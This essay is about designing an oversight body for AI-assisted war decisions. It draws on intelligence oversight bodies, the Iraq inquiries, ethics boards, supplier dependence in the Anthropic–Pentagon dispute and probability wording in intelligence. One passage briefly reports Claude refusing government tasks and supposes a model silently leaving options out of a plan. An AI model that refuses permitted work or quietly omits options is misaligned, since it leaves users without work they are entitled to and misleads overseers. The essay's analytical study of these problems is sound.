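France is the only country in the table that reserves seats for politicians. Its CNCTR has two members from each house of parliament, two from the Council of State, two from the Court of Cassation, and one expert in electronic communications. The legislators give parliament a direct view of secret surveillance that a committee of judges and engineers could not provide.

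The Dutch debate of September 2026 shows why that might matter. Martin Bosma, of the right-wing PVV, said it was frustrating to speak for his party on the intelligence services when he knows so little about them. The party leaders who sit on the closed intelligence committee know a great deal, but in his view their report reveals almost nothing. The French legislators must keep secrets too, so they could not have told him much more, but they can object inside the commission before surveillance begins.

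The CNCTR only advises, but since 2021, any surveillance the prime minister authorises against its advice has gone to the Council of State, which must rule within 24 hours. The intelligence service generally has to wait for the ruling unless the prime minister declares an urgent need to start.

A similar rule could strengthen an advisory body on the use of force without giving it a veto. Courts would be an awkward choice for the second opinion because judges in many countries are reluctant to rule on whether to fight a war. Instead, the government could be required to tell the leaders of the main parliamentary parties, in confidence, that it was acting against the body's advice. This would take an hour and give ministers a reason to read the advice before acting.

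Australia gives the whole responsibility to one person, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who can compel witnesses and documents during an inquiry but can only make recommendations. The law does not require the inspector-general to come from any particular profession. Two recent inspectors-general, Margaret Stone and Christopher Jessup, were former Federal Court judges, and the office relies on its staff for other skills.

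One inspector can reach a conclusion without waiting for a committee to agree, and is clearly responsible for it. But the inspector has to know when to doubt the staff's advice on a subject outside his or her own profession. In the invented case, a former judge would have to choose between an engineer who trusted the warning and an analyst who didn't, with no colleague of equal rank to discuss it with. However well this arrangement works for inspections, it asks too much of one person on the eve of a war.

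### Two inquiries into the Iraq war

Britain's Iraq Inquiry began in 2009 under Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant. Its other members were the historians Sir Lawrence Freedman and Sir Martin Gilbert, the former ambassador Sir Roderic Lyne, and Baroness Prashar, who had led several public bodies. Critics soon pointed out that none of them was a lawyer or a military officer. To fill these gaps, the inquiry appointed as advisers Dame Rosalyn Higgins, a former president of the International Court of Justice, and General Sir Roger Wheeler, a former head of the British Army.

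The Dutch government appointed its committee the same year. Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Supreme Court, chaired it. The other six members included Nico Schrijver, a professor of international law, and Peter van Walsum, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Netherlands had supported the invasion politically but had not joined it militarily.

The two panels treated the law differently. The Davids Committee concluded in January 2010 that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law. The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, left the question of whether the war was legal to a properly constituted court, but said that the circumstances in which the government decided it had a legal basis were "far from satisfactory".

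Membership partly explains why the Dutch committee reached a conclusion on the legality of the Iraq war and the British inquiry did not. The Dutch committee was led by a senior judge and included an international lawyer, so it could defend a legal conclusion under its own authority. Chilcot and his colleagues could only have repeated the advice of Higgins, who did not sign the report. The two bodies also had different tasks. The Dutch committee's task expressly included international law, while the British government had set up its inquiry to establish what happened and learn lessons. A finding of illegality would also have had graver consequences in Britain, which had sent tens of thousands of troops.

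The British members were well suited to reconstructing decisions from documents. For example, they traced how the attorney general's office asked Tony Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches of its obligations. Blair's office confirmed it the next day, but the inquiry could not establish what evidence he relied on. Historians and former officials could find that gap by reading the correspondence in order. An investigator would need the same skill to discover who turned a score into a percentage.

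The two panels reached similar conclusions about intelligence despite their different members. The Iraq Inquiry found that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. The Davids Committee found that the Dutch services had been more cautious than the ministers who used their assessments. Both panels could compare the original assessments with what ministers said in public, which requires access to the papers and patience more than training in any one profession. Two inquiries are too few to prove this, but they suggest an after-the-fact review could do a good deal without a full set of specialists.

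Finding the fault at the time required more specific knowledge, either of weapons or of action films. The Iraq Inquiry described a 2002 report in which a source for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, mentioned chemical agents in glass containers. Someone pointed out that chemical munitions do not usually contain glass, and that the Hollywood film *The Rock* had shown nerve agent in glass beads.

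The Davids Committee took about ten months, and the Iraq Inquiry took seven years, partly because of disputes over which documents it could publish. Both were too slow to help a cabinet that must decide within days, but the difference in how they included legal expertise still matters for a standing body. If members must decide whether evidence meets a legal test, a lawyer should be among those who sign the advice, because an outside adviser's opinion is easier to leave out.

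### Weapons reviews and ethics advice

Sweden has had a delegation to review new weapons since 1974, and it has included lawyers, military officers, engineers and doctors. This mix follows from the questions the delegation has to answer. The doctors, for example, are there because international law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and a lawyer can't judge whether a weapon does so without knowing its effects on the human body.

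Such a delegation can ask for changes while a weapon is still in development, when they are relatively cheap, and it can wait months for test results. It would probably never see a warning system or a chatbot that summarises intelligence, since neither is a weapon, and its doctors could contribute little during a false alarm. Its closest counterpart would be the peacetime review of automated systems that can return fire.

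The British defence ministry's AI ethics panel, created in 2021, is closer to Sienknecht's subject. One of the ministry's most senior officials chaired it, and its members came from universities, law, industry, civil society and the ministry itself. The panel advised on the ministry's 2022 ethical principles for military AI, which cover matters such as human responsibility, understanding of the systems, and reliability.

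Because of this mix, people critical of military AI could challenge a draft before it became policy, and officials could explain what the armed forces needed. But the panel advised on policy and did not approve individual systems. A minister cannot tell from a principle that users should understand their AI whether the analyst who wrote a particular brief understood the score in it. To find out, someone would have to see the brief and the score and speak to the analyst, and the panel's members had no standing right to do any of this.

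## Allocating seats and protecting independence

An oversight body has to answer questions that call for more than a dozen kinds of expertise. That is too many for a group that may have to agree on its advice in one afternoon, so whoever chooses its members has to decide which experts need a seat. They also have to keep the members independent of the people they scrutinise.

Nobody has compared oversight bodies of different sizes or terms of office for decisions on war. The closest experience comes from technology companies' ethics boards, but a company's products are very different from a cabinet's decision to fight. Most of what follows is therefore argument, with those boards as examples.

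### How many members

Company ethics boards have had between 5 and 22 members. Large boards can divide the work and draw on more kinds of experience, but discussion is slower, agreement is harder, and it is difficult to find enough qualified people. Members of a small board know each other well, but one person with a conflict of interest has much more influence.

In a crisis, time is the main limit on the body's size. If members have three hours to discuss a warning, each gets 12 minutes on a body of 15, 20 minutes on a body of nine, and 36 minutes on a body of five. Five people could have the best conversation, but each would have to cover two or three skills, and nobody else could check their work. Nine is a reasonable compromise, although eight or ten would probably work as well.

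### Members, advisers and staff

The body needs a member with a particular skill if it will need that skill on the night of a warning and the other members would not notice its absence. Seven skills meet both conditions: statistics, systems engineering, intelligence analysis, military operations, knowledge of the adversary's region, the international law on resorting to force, and experience of ministerial office. The invented warning required the first six, and the seventh helps the body write advice that ministers will not misread.

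Other skills matter mostly before a crisis, so advisers can supply them. These include data provenance, human factors, procurement, the domestic law on authorising force, and ethics. Serving officers and analysts are also suited to the adviser role. Members may find it easy to ignore an adviser, so the rules could let any adviser file a written objection and require the members to answer it.

The body should hire its own staff to run tests, keep records and draft reports, because officials on loan from the defence ministry will want to return to jobs there and may avoid criticising it. It could also pay an outside firm to audit a system or test it by attacking it. If the ministry already uses that firm, though, the firm would be checking its own work.

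Seniority matters too, because an advisory body relies on ministers listening to its advice, and they are more likely to listen to a retired general than to a major. But the major may have used the software recently. Recruiting senior people as members and junior people as advisers and staff gives the body some influence and some recent experience.

### An illustrative body of nine

This membership is invented to show how the seven skills could fit into nine seats, with at least two members holding each skill.

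| Member | Essential skills | First term ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. University statistician who evaluates machine-learning models | Statistics | Year 2 |
| 2. Engineer who has built warning systems | Statistics, systems engineering | Year 4 |
| 3. Systems engineer from aviation safety | Systems engineering | Year 6 |
| 4. Retired intelligence analyst who specialised in the neighbour | Intelligence analysis, regional knowledge | Year 6 |
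| 5. Retired officer who moved from operations to defence intelligence | Military operations, intelligence analysis | Year 4 |
| 6. Recently retired military planner | Military operations | Year 2 |
| 7. International lawyer who has been a minister | International law, ministerial experience | Year 4 |
| 8. Former foreign ministry lawyer, later ambassador in the region | International law, regional knowledge | Year 2 |
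| 9. Former minister | Ministerial experience | Year 6 |

Five of the nine members each have two essential skills, and people with such combinations are rare. A government that can't find them has to add seats or accept less coverage of the essential skills.

Two experts in each skill can check each other's work, and one can stand in if the other is ill or travelling. Suppose the body can reach any given member in time with a probability of 0.8. The chance of reaching at least one of *n* experts is then 1 − 0.2ⁿ:

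| Experts in a skill | Chance of reaching at least one | The same chance if one of them is recused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 96% |

A recusal, in which a member has to stand aside because of a conflict of interest, reduces the body's coverage of expertise as much as losing an expert altogether.

These figures optimistically assume that members are unavailable independently of each other. A public holiday or a cyber attack on the secure telephone network could make all of them unreachable at once. Suppose such an event accounts for 10 percentage points of each member's 20 per cent chance of being unreachable. Two experts then give 89 per cent cover and three give 90 per cent. Adding more experts cannot raise cover above 90 per cent, so a second secure line would help more than a third statistician.

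The chance of covering all seven skills at once is lower than the chance of covering any one of them. A body with one expert in each skill would cover all seven only 21 per cent of the time. The nine members in the example would do so about 78 per cent of the time. Adding one on-call adviser for each skill would raise this to about 95 per cent, if the advisers were as easy to reach as the members.

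Recusals reduce these figures quickly. If member 2 must stand aside because she built the system that raised the alarm, the body depends on member 1 for statistics and on member 3 for systems engineering. Without advisers, the chance of covering all seven skills falls from 78 to 53 per cent. If member 4 also stands aside because he used the system as an analyst, the chance falls to 39 per cent.

### Who appoints, and for how long

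Ministers could appoint the members. Ministers answer to voters for their choices and can fill a vacancy quickly, but they have an obvious reason to prefer people who will not embarrass them. Parliament could appoint the members instead, which would give the opposition a say, though parties might then divide the seats among themselves.

A third option is for the body to choose its own members. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that overseers need control over their own membership. Both sit on the board that reviews Meta's decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts, so they are defending the model they work under, and their argument concerns private companies. A body that helps oversee a state's use of force needs some connection to voters, and members who pick their successors may keep picking people like themselves.

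An outside nominating committee could combine some of these advantages. It might include a retired judge, the head of the national academy of sciences and legislators from several parties. It would propose two candidates for each seat, the head of government would choose one, and parliament's intelligence committee could reject the choice. This process takes months, so it has to happen well before any crisis.

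The first appointments need the most care. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI and closed it about a week later, after protests over two of its members, the president of a right-wing think tank and the head of a drone company. Both may have been qualified, but their expertise was of little use once the council had lost its credibility.

Long terms let members build experience, which is important for a body that might face a real crisis once a decade, but short terms make it harder for members to grow too close to the people they oversee. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can serve two further terms. If a minister controls renewal, members may soften their criticism as the date approaches. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the company's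 directors, for giving its trustees only one-year terms.

A single six-year term would suit the example. Three members would leave every two years, and the table sets the first terms so that the two experts in any skill never leave together. Each new member would therefore have a colleague who had done the same work for at least two years. The technical members' knowledge would become dated over six years, so the body would need advisers who still work with the newest systems.

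Money also affects independence. Unpaid seats tend to go to people with other income, and in this field much of that income comes from defence suppliers. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and scheduled two official meetings a year. An oversight body that has to test warning systems needs far more of its members' time. Yoshino and Lemos want funding that a company cannot take back. Many parliaments cannot make funding irrevocable because they cannot bind their successors, but they could approve a budget for several years at a time so that ministers couldn't cut it after an unwelcome report.

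### Security clearance

All nine members need to see secret material, which reduces the number of possible candidates. Suppose 100 statisticians in a medium-sized country could do the job. Of these, 50 have the required nationality, 25 of those would accept the vetting and the limits on what they can publish, and 20 of those would pass the vetting. If half of the 20 have recently worked for the ministry or one of its suppliers, excluding them leaves ten. These proportions are invented, but every real search involves similar steps.

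The last two steps work against each other. Most people who already hold a clearance got it by working for the government or its contractors, so a ministry that needs someone quickly will tend to find someone with a conflict of interest. Academics with no such ties may wait months for vetting. Ministries should therefore start early and vet several reserve candidates for each skill.

Vetting is hardest on regional specialists. The person who best understands the neighbouring country may have grown up there or have parents who still live there, and American vetting guidelines treat close relatives abroad as a possible security concern. A body whose members have no personal ties to that country could end up with nobody who has spent much time there.

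Vetting also gives power to those who do it. An intelligence service that vets candidates for the body that will oversee it can keep out critics. A government could also remove a member later by withdrawing their clearance. An independent judge should therefore hear appeals against both refusals and withdrawals. Some countries exempt certain overseers from vetting. Members of the US Congress, for example, need no clearance because their election entitles them to see secrets. A state could exempt the oversight body's members by law, but its intelligence partners might then refuse to let those members see the reports they share.

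Some work needs no security clearance. For example, a human factors specialist could test how analysts interpret a made-up score, and an engineer could examine the commercial version of a model. The cleared members would then have to check that the findings apply to the classified version.

### The chair, and whether to vote

The chair decides who speaks and for how long, and presents the advice to ministers. A judge would be used to hearing both sides, and a scientist would probably notice technical evasions, but ministers may find it easiest to believe a former minister. In the example, member 9 would chair. Member 9 has only one essential skill, so the body loses little expertise while member 9 runs the meeting. The chair should not have served in the government that bought the system. Member 1 or 3 could be deputy, so that someone technical also helps set the agenda. The members should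 elect both, because a chair chosen by the prime minister may feel obliged to protect the prime minister.

Voting is quick and always produces a result, but it counts every opinion equally, even when only one member has checked the point in dispute. Suppose the members vote seven to two that the invented warning is sound, and the two dissenters are the statistician and the engineer, who have discovered that the score is not a probability. The result alone would mislead ministers.

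Consensus gives the two a veto over the wording, so the others have to listen to them. But it takes longer, puts heavy pressure on the last person to disagree, and may lead nine people with a deadline to settle on a sentence vague enough for everyone to accept. Under either system, groups don't reliably correct their members' mistakes. If the first few speakers agree, later speakers may keep their doubts to themselves, and the group can end up more confident and more wrong than its members were at the start.

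Separate signed findings would avoid much of this. The two statisticians would sign a paragraph on what the score means, the two lawyers would sign one on which facts the law requires, and so on. Any member could attach a dissent. Ministers would then see which part of the case was weak and which members thought so. The members would vote only on procedure and on whether to object formally to the use of the AI evidence. They should write down their views before the discussion, and the chair should speak last.

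A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, can also stop the body from reporting. With the same 0.8 probability, the body could assemble at least five of its nine members 98 per cent of the time, but at least seven only 74 per cent. A quorum of seven would therefore prevent it from reporting in about one crisis in four. Even a body that meets its quorum might lack an intelligence analyst, so the rules should require the report to name any essential skill that was missing.

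A member whose dissent has no effect can still resign. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's board did so in 2022, after the company announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Members of a body that handles secrets often could not explain their reasons in public, as Axon's members could, so the rules should let a member who resigns explain why to parliament's intelligence committee.

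### People who built, bought or used the system

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued in 2000 that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through limited terms and independent courts. By the same reasoning, the designers of an oversight body should assume that some members will lack the competence they need and that others will have reasons not to use theirs. These problems are hard to solve together because the people who know a warning system best have built it, bought it or worked with it, and all of them have something to lose if the body finds a serious fault.

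Sienknecht would give seats to developers, integrators and decision makers. The old rule that nobody may judge their own case counts against this. She could fairly reply that the rule comes from courts and that her proposed body would only advise. A developer on the body can quickly answer questions that outsiders would need much longer to investigate, and officials who helped to write the advice may be more willing to follow it.

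Her reply would be stronger if the body only gave technical advice. But the body would also help decide who is responsible for what, so a developer with a seat would have a say in how much blame developers can receive. In Erskine's collection, Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht themselves call for research on imbalances of power between developers, integrators and users, which is a reason to be careful about which of these groups gets a seat.

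Current decision makers should not be members of the oversight body. They have a conflict of interest in every crisis because the decision under scrutiny is always theirs, so a recusal rule would exclude them whenever the body's advice mattered most. They can instead read the draft advice and say whether they understand it.

Developers have a conflict of interest over their own company's systems, and also over a rival's, since a bad report on one product may help to sell another. Former developers can serve if they stand aside from those cases. Integrators are valuable because they understand both developers and users, but Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht say that organisations often overlook them or don't know that they exist. They are also harder to place than developers, because an integrator who has connected a ministry's systems for ten years may have worked on nearly all of them. Such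 a person would be more useful as an adviser than as a member who would often have to stand aside.

Several remedies are available, and each has a cost:

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser status | The body keeps the person's knowledge but gives them no say | An adviser can still choose which facts to mention |
| Recusal | The person can serve on every other case | Cover falls, and the person may not admit to a conflict |
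| Cooling-off period | Loyalties and job prospects have time to fade | Knowledge of the technology also fades |
| Outside appointment | Members owe nothing to the minister | It does nothing about a member's ties to a supplier |

Cooling-off periods do particular harm in this field, because a five-year wait would exclude anyone who had worked for a developer since language models came into wide use. A better rule would combine a short general wait, perhaps 18 months, with a permanent ban on judging any system the member helped to build, buy or approve. Members should also sell their shares in suppliers and agree not to work for a supplier for some time after leaving the body, since the hope of a future job can influence someone as much as a past job.

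The body should settle recusals in peacetime so that nobody has to argue about them when a warning comes. When a member joins, an outside ethics official could record which systems that member may not judge. The body could also use these records to find gaps, such as a system that neither engineer may examine, while there is still time to appoint a reserve.

Officials could abuse a recusal rule. A ministry that wanted to get rid of a difficult engineer might ask her opinion on an early design and then claim she had helped build the system. Work that a member does for the oversight body should therefore never count as a conflict of interest.

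The rule also applies to the body itself. If members told ministers that a warning was sound and it proved false, they would later be reviewing their own mistake. They should give evidence, because they know the case best, but people who took no part in the advice should write that section of the review. Parliament's intelligence committee could choose these people from former members.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

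Conflicts of interest are harder to manage because governments buy AI from relatively few companies. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, treats AI as part of a larger system that includes data, connectivity, energy, computing capacity and a workforce. Her brief for Erskine's collection examines how power is concentrated in this system and argues that depending on it could change a government's calculations about going to war. For example, a government whose warning system runs on another country's computers might hesitate to act against that country's wishes, or might lose the system if it did.

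She recommends that Australia map its dependencies, forecast future ones, and build its own public capabilities where needed. The oversight body could use such a map to see which warning systems would fail together. She also includes the workforce, which matters for choosing members. If a few companies employ most of the people who understand the most advanced models, the body's experts and the ministry's systems may come from the same companies.

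In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed how quickly a relationship with a supplier can break down. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

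Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the department's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works, which the company could easily have corrected if asked.

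On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. They also found that this designation was unrelated to Anthropic's public statements.

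On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

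Much of the argument concerned a technical question, whether a supplier can influence a model the military already uses. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The appeals court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The same could be true of almost any commercial model, so the members of an oversight body should ask how the supplier could influence the model, whichever company wins the contract.

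They should also test what a model declines to do. The court cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved the problems. A refusal that an analyst can see does little harm, but a model might also leave options out of a plan without any indication. This could happen because the supplier had restricted the model, or because the supplier had removed a restriction at the ministry's request and the change had side effects.

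Replacing a supplier creates more work for an oversight body. The Pentagon planned to stop using Anthropic's products by 30 September, and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. An oversight body in that position would have to discard most of its test results and test several new models, possibly during a war. It would need enough staff to do this and the courage to tell ministers that nobody had yet tested the replacement.

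A body that drew its technical experts from Anthropic and three rival companies would also have trouble with recusals. A former Anthropic employee could hardly judge whether to stop using Claude, and former employees of the rivals would be judging a decision that might bring their old companies a large contract. If both of the body's statisticians came from these four companies, it might have no statistician left for the question. At least one expert in each technical skill should therefore come from elsewhere, such as a university or an aviation safety agency. That person may know less about the newest models but could still take part when the others had to recuse themselves.

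## Words that engineers, lawyers and officers use differently

Separate signed findings help only if the other members and the ministers understand them as their writers intended. Nine people can approve the same sentence and each mean something different by it, because each profession has given its own meaning to many of the ordinary English words they need.

The table lists seven of these words. The engineering meanings mostly follow the ISO 9000 quality standard and MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard. The legal meanings come from the law on resorting to force, the law of targeting, and the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The last column follows American military doctrine and intelligence standards, and usage elsewhere may differ.

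| Term | Engineers and statisticians | Lawyers | Officers and intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A model's score for its own output, or how often a method's intervals contain the true value | No fixed meaning; the nearest idea is the standard of proof | How sound the basis for a judgement is |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | A danger that a party may have accepted, and so cannot use as an excuse | A possible loss that a commander may accept for the sake of the mission |
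| Validation | Evidence that a system suits its intended use; in machine learning, also a check on data set aside for tuning | Confirmation that an act or document has legal force | A check that a target fits the commander's guidance and the law |
| Proportionality | A constant ratio between two quantities | For resorting to force, no more than stopping the attack requires; for targeting, no excessive civilian harm | Usually the targeting test |
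| Imminent | Whatever period the developers chose when they labelled the data | Disputed: about to happen, or at the last point when the state could stop it | Close enough to need a response, though not always immediate |
| Autonomous | Able to do a task without human intervention | No agreed treaty definition | Of a weapon: able to select and attack targets without further human action |
| Control | Keeping a system's behaviour close to a set value | Enough direction over a group to make a state responsible for its acts | Authority over forces |

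A word's meaning can also vary within one government. For Britain's register of national risks, departments judge the likelihood of accidents and severe weather over five years, but of terrorist and cyber attacks over two, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Ministers told that the risk of attack is "high" therefore need to ask what period that covers, and whether "high" describes the chance of an attack or the damage it would do.

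"Imminent" can cause a more serious misunderstanding. An older UK government scale of terrorist threats reserved its top level for an attack "expected imminently", without specifying a number of days. An analyst familiar with that scale might write "imminent" to mean that the police should act now. A lawyer could read the same word as a claim that the state may use force in self-defence.

### Validation and control in a decision

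Suppose an engineer from the supplier tells the body on the day of the invented warning that the model "has been validated". She means that it did well on validation data, the part of the historical record the developers set aside to choose between versions of the model. This is weaker evidence than a test on data they had never used.

The retired military planner on the body understands "validated" differently. In targeting, staff validate a particular target before an attack, so he assumes someone has checked this morning's warning against other evidence. He tells the chair that no further check is necessary. Ministers then start preparing a strike when they might otherwise have sent another satellite over the depots. If he had asked what the supplier validated, and when, he would have learned that nobody had checked the warning.

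The word "control" could mislead ministers well before a crisis. Suppose a minister asks whether armed underwater vehicles that can return fire will stay under human control. The engineer says yes, because the control software keeps them on course. The officer also says yes, because a named commander has authority over them. The lawyer takes both answers to mean a person could stop a vehicle from firing, and advises the minister on that basis.

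The minister sends the vehicles into disputed waters. But a message may take minutes to reach a submerged vehicle, which can fire within seconds, so nobody can stop the shot. If the minister had asked who could stop a shot and how long they would have, she might have kept the vehicles out of those waters or had engineers disable the automatic response.

### "Serious possibility"

People know to ask about an unfamiliar technical term. They rarely ask what "likely" means, which makes words for probability harder to police.

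In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent described how he discovered the problem. He was one of the senior officials who produced the US government's main intelligence estimates. In March 1951 they judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

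Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what probability they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent. This seems to have disturbed him more than the State Department's misreading, since the board had worked on the text together and believed it agreed. Members of an oversight body who wrote down their own numbers first would notice such a disagreement.

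Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned odds to five expressions, from "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take about 6) to "almost certainly not" (7 per cent, give or take about 5). They had started with 11 expressions but cut the list because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They also wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with a word such as "serious".

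Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted fixed definitions. Their best argument was that many readers take only a general impression from a carefully chosen word. Even people who liked definitions used different ones. Photo-interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". A reader using Kent's table would therefore have been less sure of a "probable" missile site than the photo-interpreter who reported it.

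### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded that a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles and bring down Fidel Castro had "a fair chance of ultimate success". A fair chance can mean a good one or a middling one. Later accounts often put the staff's private estimate at about 30 per cent, but the chiefs' written conclusions contain no number.

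Those conclusions contained serious reservations. The chiefs called the supply arrangements "marginal at best". They expected the Cuban army to overcome the landing force eventually unless there was a popular uprising or substantial reinforcement, and their information on how well the exiles could fight was second- or third-hand. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the "fair chance" also depended on significant local support within the first two days. President Kennedy and his closest advisers discussed the assessment on 8 February. Planners later moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. There was no uprising when the exiles landed in April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

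A clearer adjective would have solved only part of this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff had put the chance of an uprising at 40 per cent, the chance of success after an uprising at 70 per cent, and the chance of success without one at zero. The overall chance of success would be 0.40 × 0.70, or 28 per cent. An officer thinking of the 70 per cent could call the plan's chances fair, and a president could miss that the uprising was itself doubtful. A written finding should therefore give the probability of the whole outcome and any condition on which it depends.

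### What numbers people put on the words

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by David Wark, was published alongside Kent's article and reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. They assigned percentages to 41 expressions, in steps of ten. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 per cent of answers fell within ten points of the most common one.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within ten points of it | Policy officials' most common answer | Officials within ten points of it |
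|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80% | 80 | 81% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

Participants agreed fairly well on the meaning of simple words such as "probably", but most of their answers for "serious possibility" were spread between 25 and 95 per cent. The policy officials generally gave lower numbers than the analysts, so a warning may seem weaker to the official who reads it than to the analyst who wrote it. "Serious possibility" was an exception, so the official who startled Kent by reading it as a low chance may not have been typical.

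Wark's survey was informal, and people who dislike putting numbers on words may not have replied. But the CIA analyst Richards Heuer later described a similar result from an experiment with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers broadly agreed on what "better than even" meant but differed widely on most other phrases.

### The American and British yardsticks

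After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, intelligence organisations adopted rules on how to express probability. Nearly all chose standard sets of words, according to *Words or numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021). The American set is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applies to all US intelligence agencies. The current British set is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

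| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
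| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The United States and Britain can use very different terms for the same probability. A 42 per cent chance of attack is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has gaps between its terms, and an exactly even chance falls into one of them. An oversight body that receives assessments from both countries should ask for the numerical estimate as well as the term.

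The UK government says analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. That concern is reasonable, but a range addresses it better than a word does. "Between 20 and 45 per cent" is plainly imprecise, and readers don't have to guess the numbers as they do with "unlikely".

### Whether readers follow the yardsticks

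An official table that gives numerical meanings for probability words can help only readers who consult it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested this in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) with 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group had no guide. A second could click on a link to the table, a third could see the numbers by hovering over the word, and a fourth saw them in brackets in the sentence.

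| How readers could see the official numbers | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Hovering over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets in the text | 66% | 82% |

Only 47 per cent of the people with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. Agreement was worst for "unlikely", and best estimates varied considerably more for the two negative terms than for "likely" and "very likely". This variation is a problem for a body that will often have to tell ministers that a warning is weaker than it looks.

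The measure of overlap is harsh. Someone who took "unlikely" to mean 25 to 35 per cent, as the British scale defines it, would score only 40 per cent against the much wider American range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, called the measure "unduly punitive". They reanalysed the data another way and still found that the usual methods fail to give writers and readers a shared meaning.

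*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports a separate experiment with 1,202 people, in which numbers produced better agreement than words alone, whether or not the numbers appeared beside words. Neither this result nor the one from Wintle and colleagues shows how a minister would read a secret report during a crisis, but a minister in a hurry seems no more likely than a volunteer to consult a table.

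Analysts may not follow the yardstick either. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, called the scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and claimed that analysts seldom consult it. The article argued that much of their best work happens in emails and phone calls, where a seven-point scale is of little use. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests the body should check what an analyst meant by "likely" even when the agency officially defines the word.

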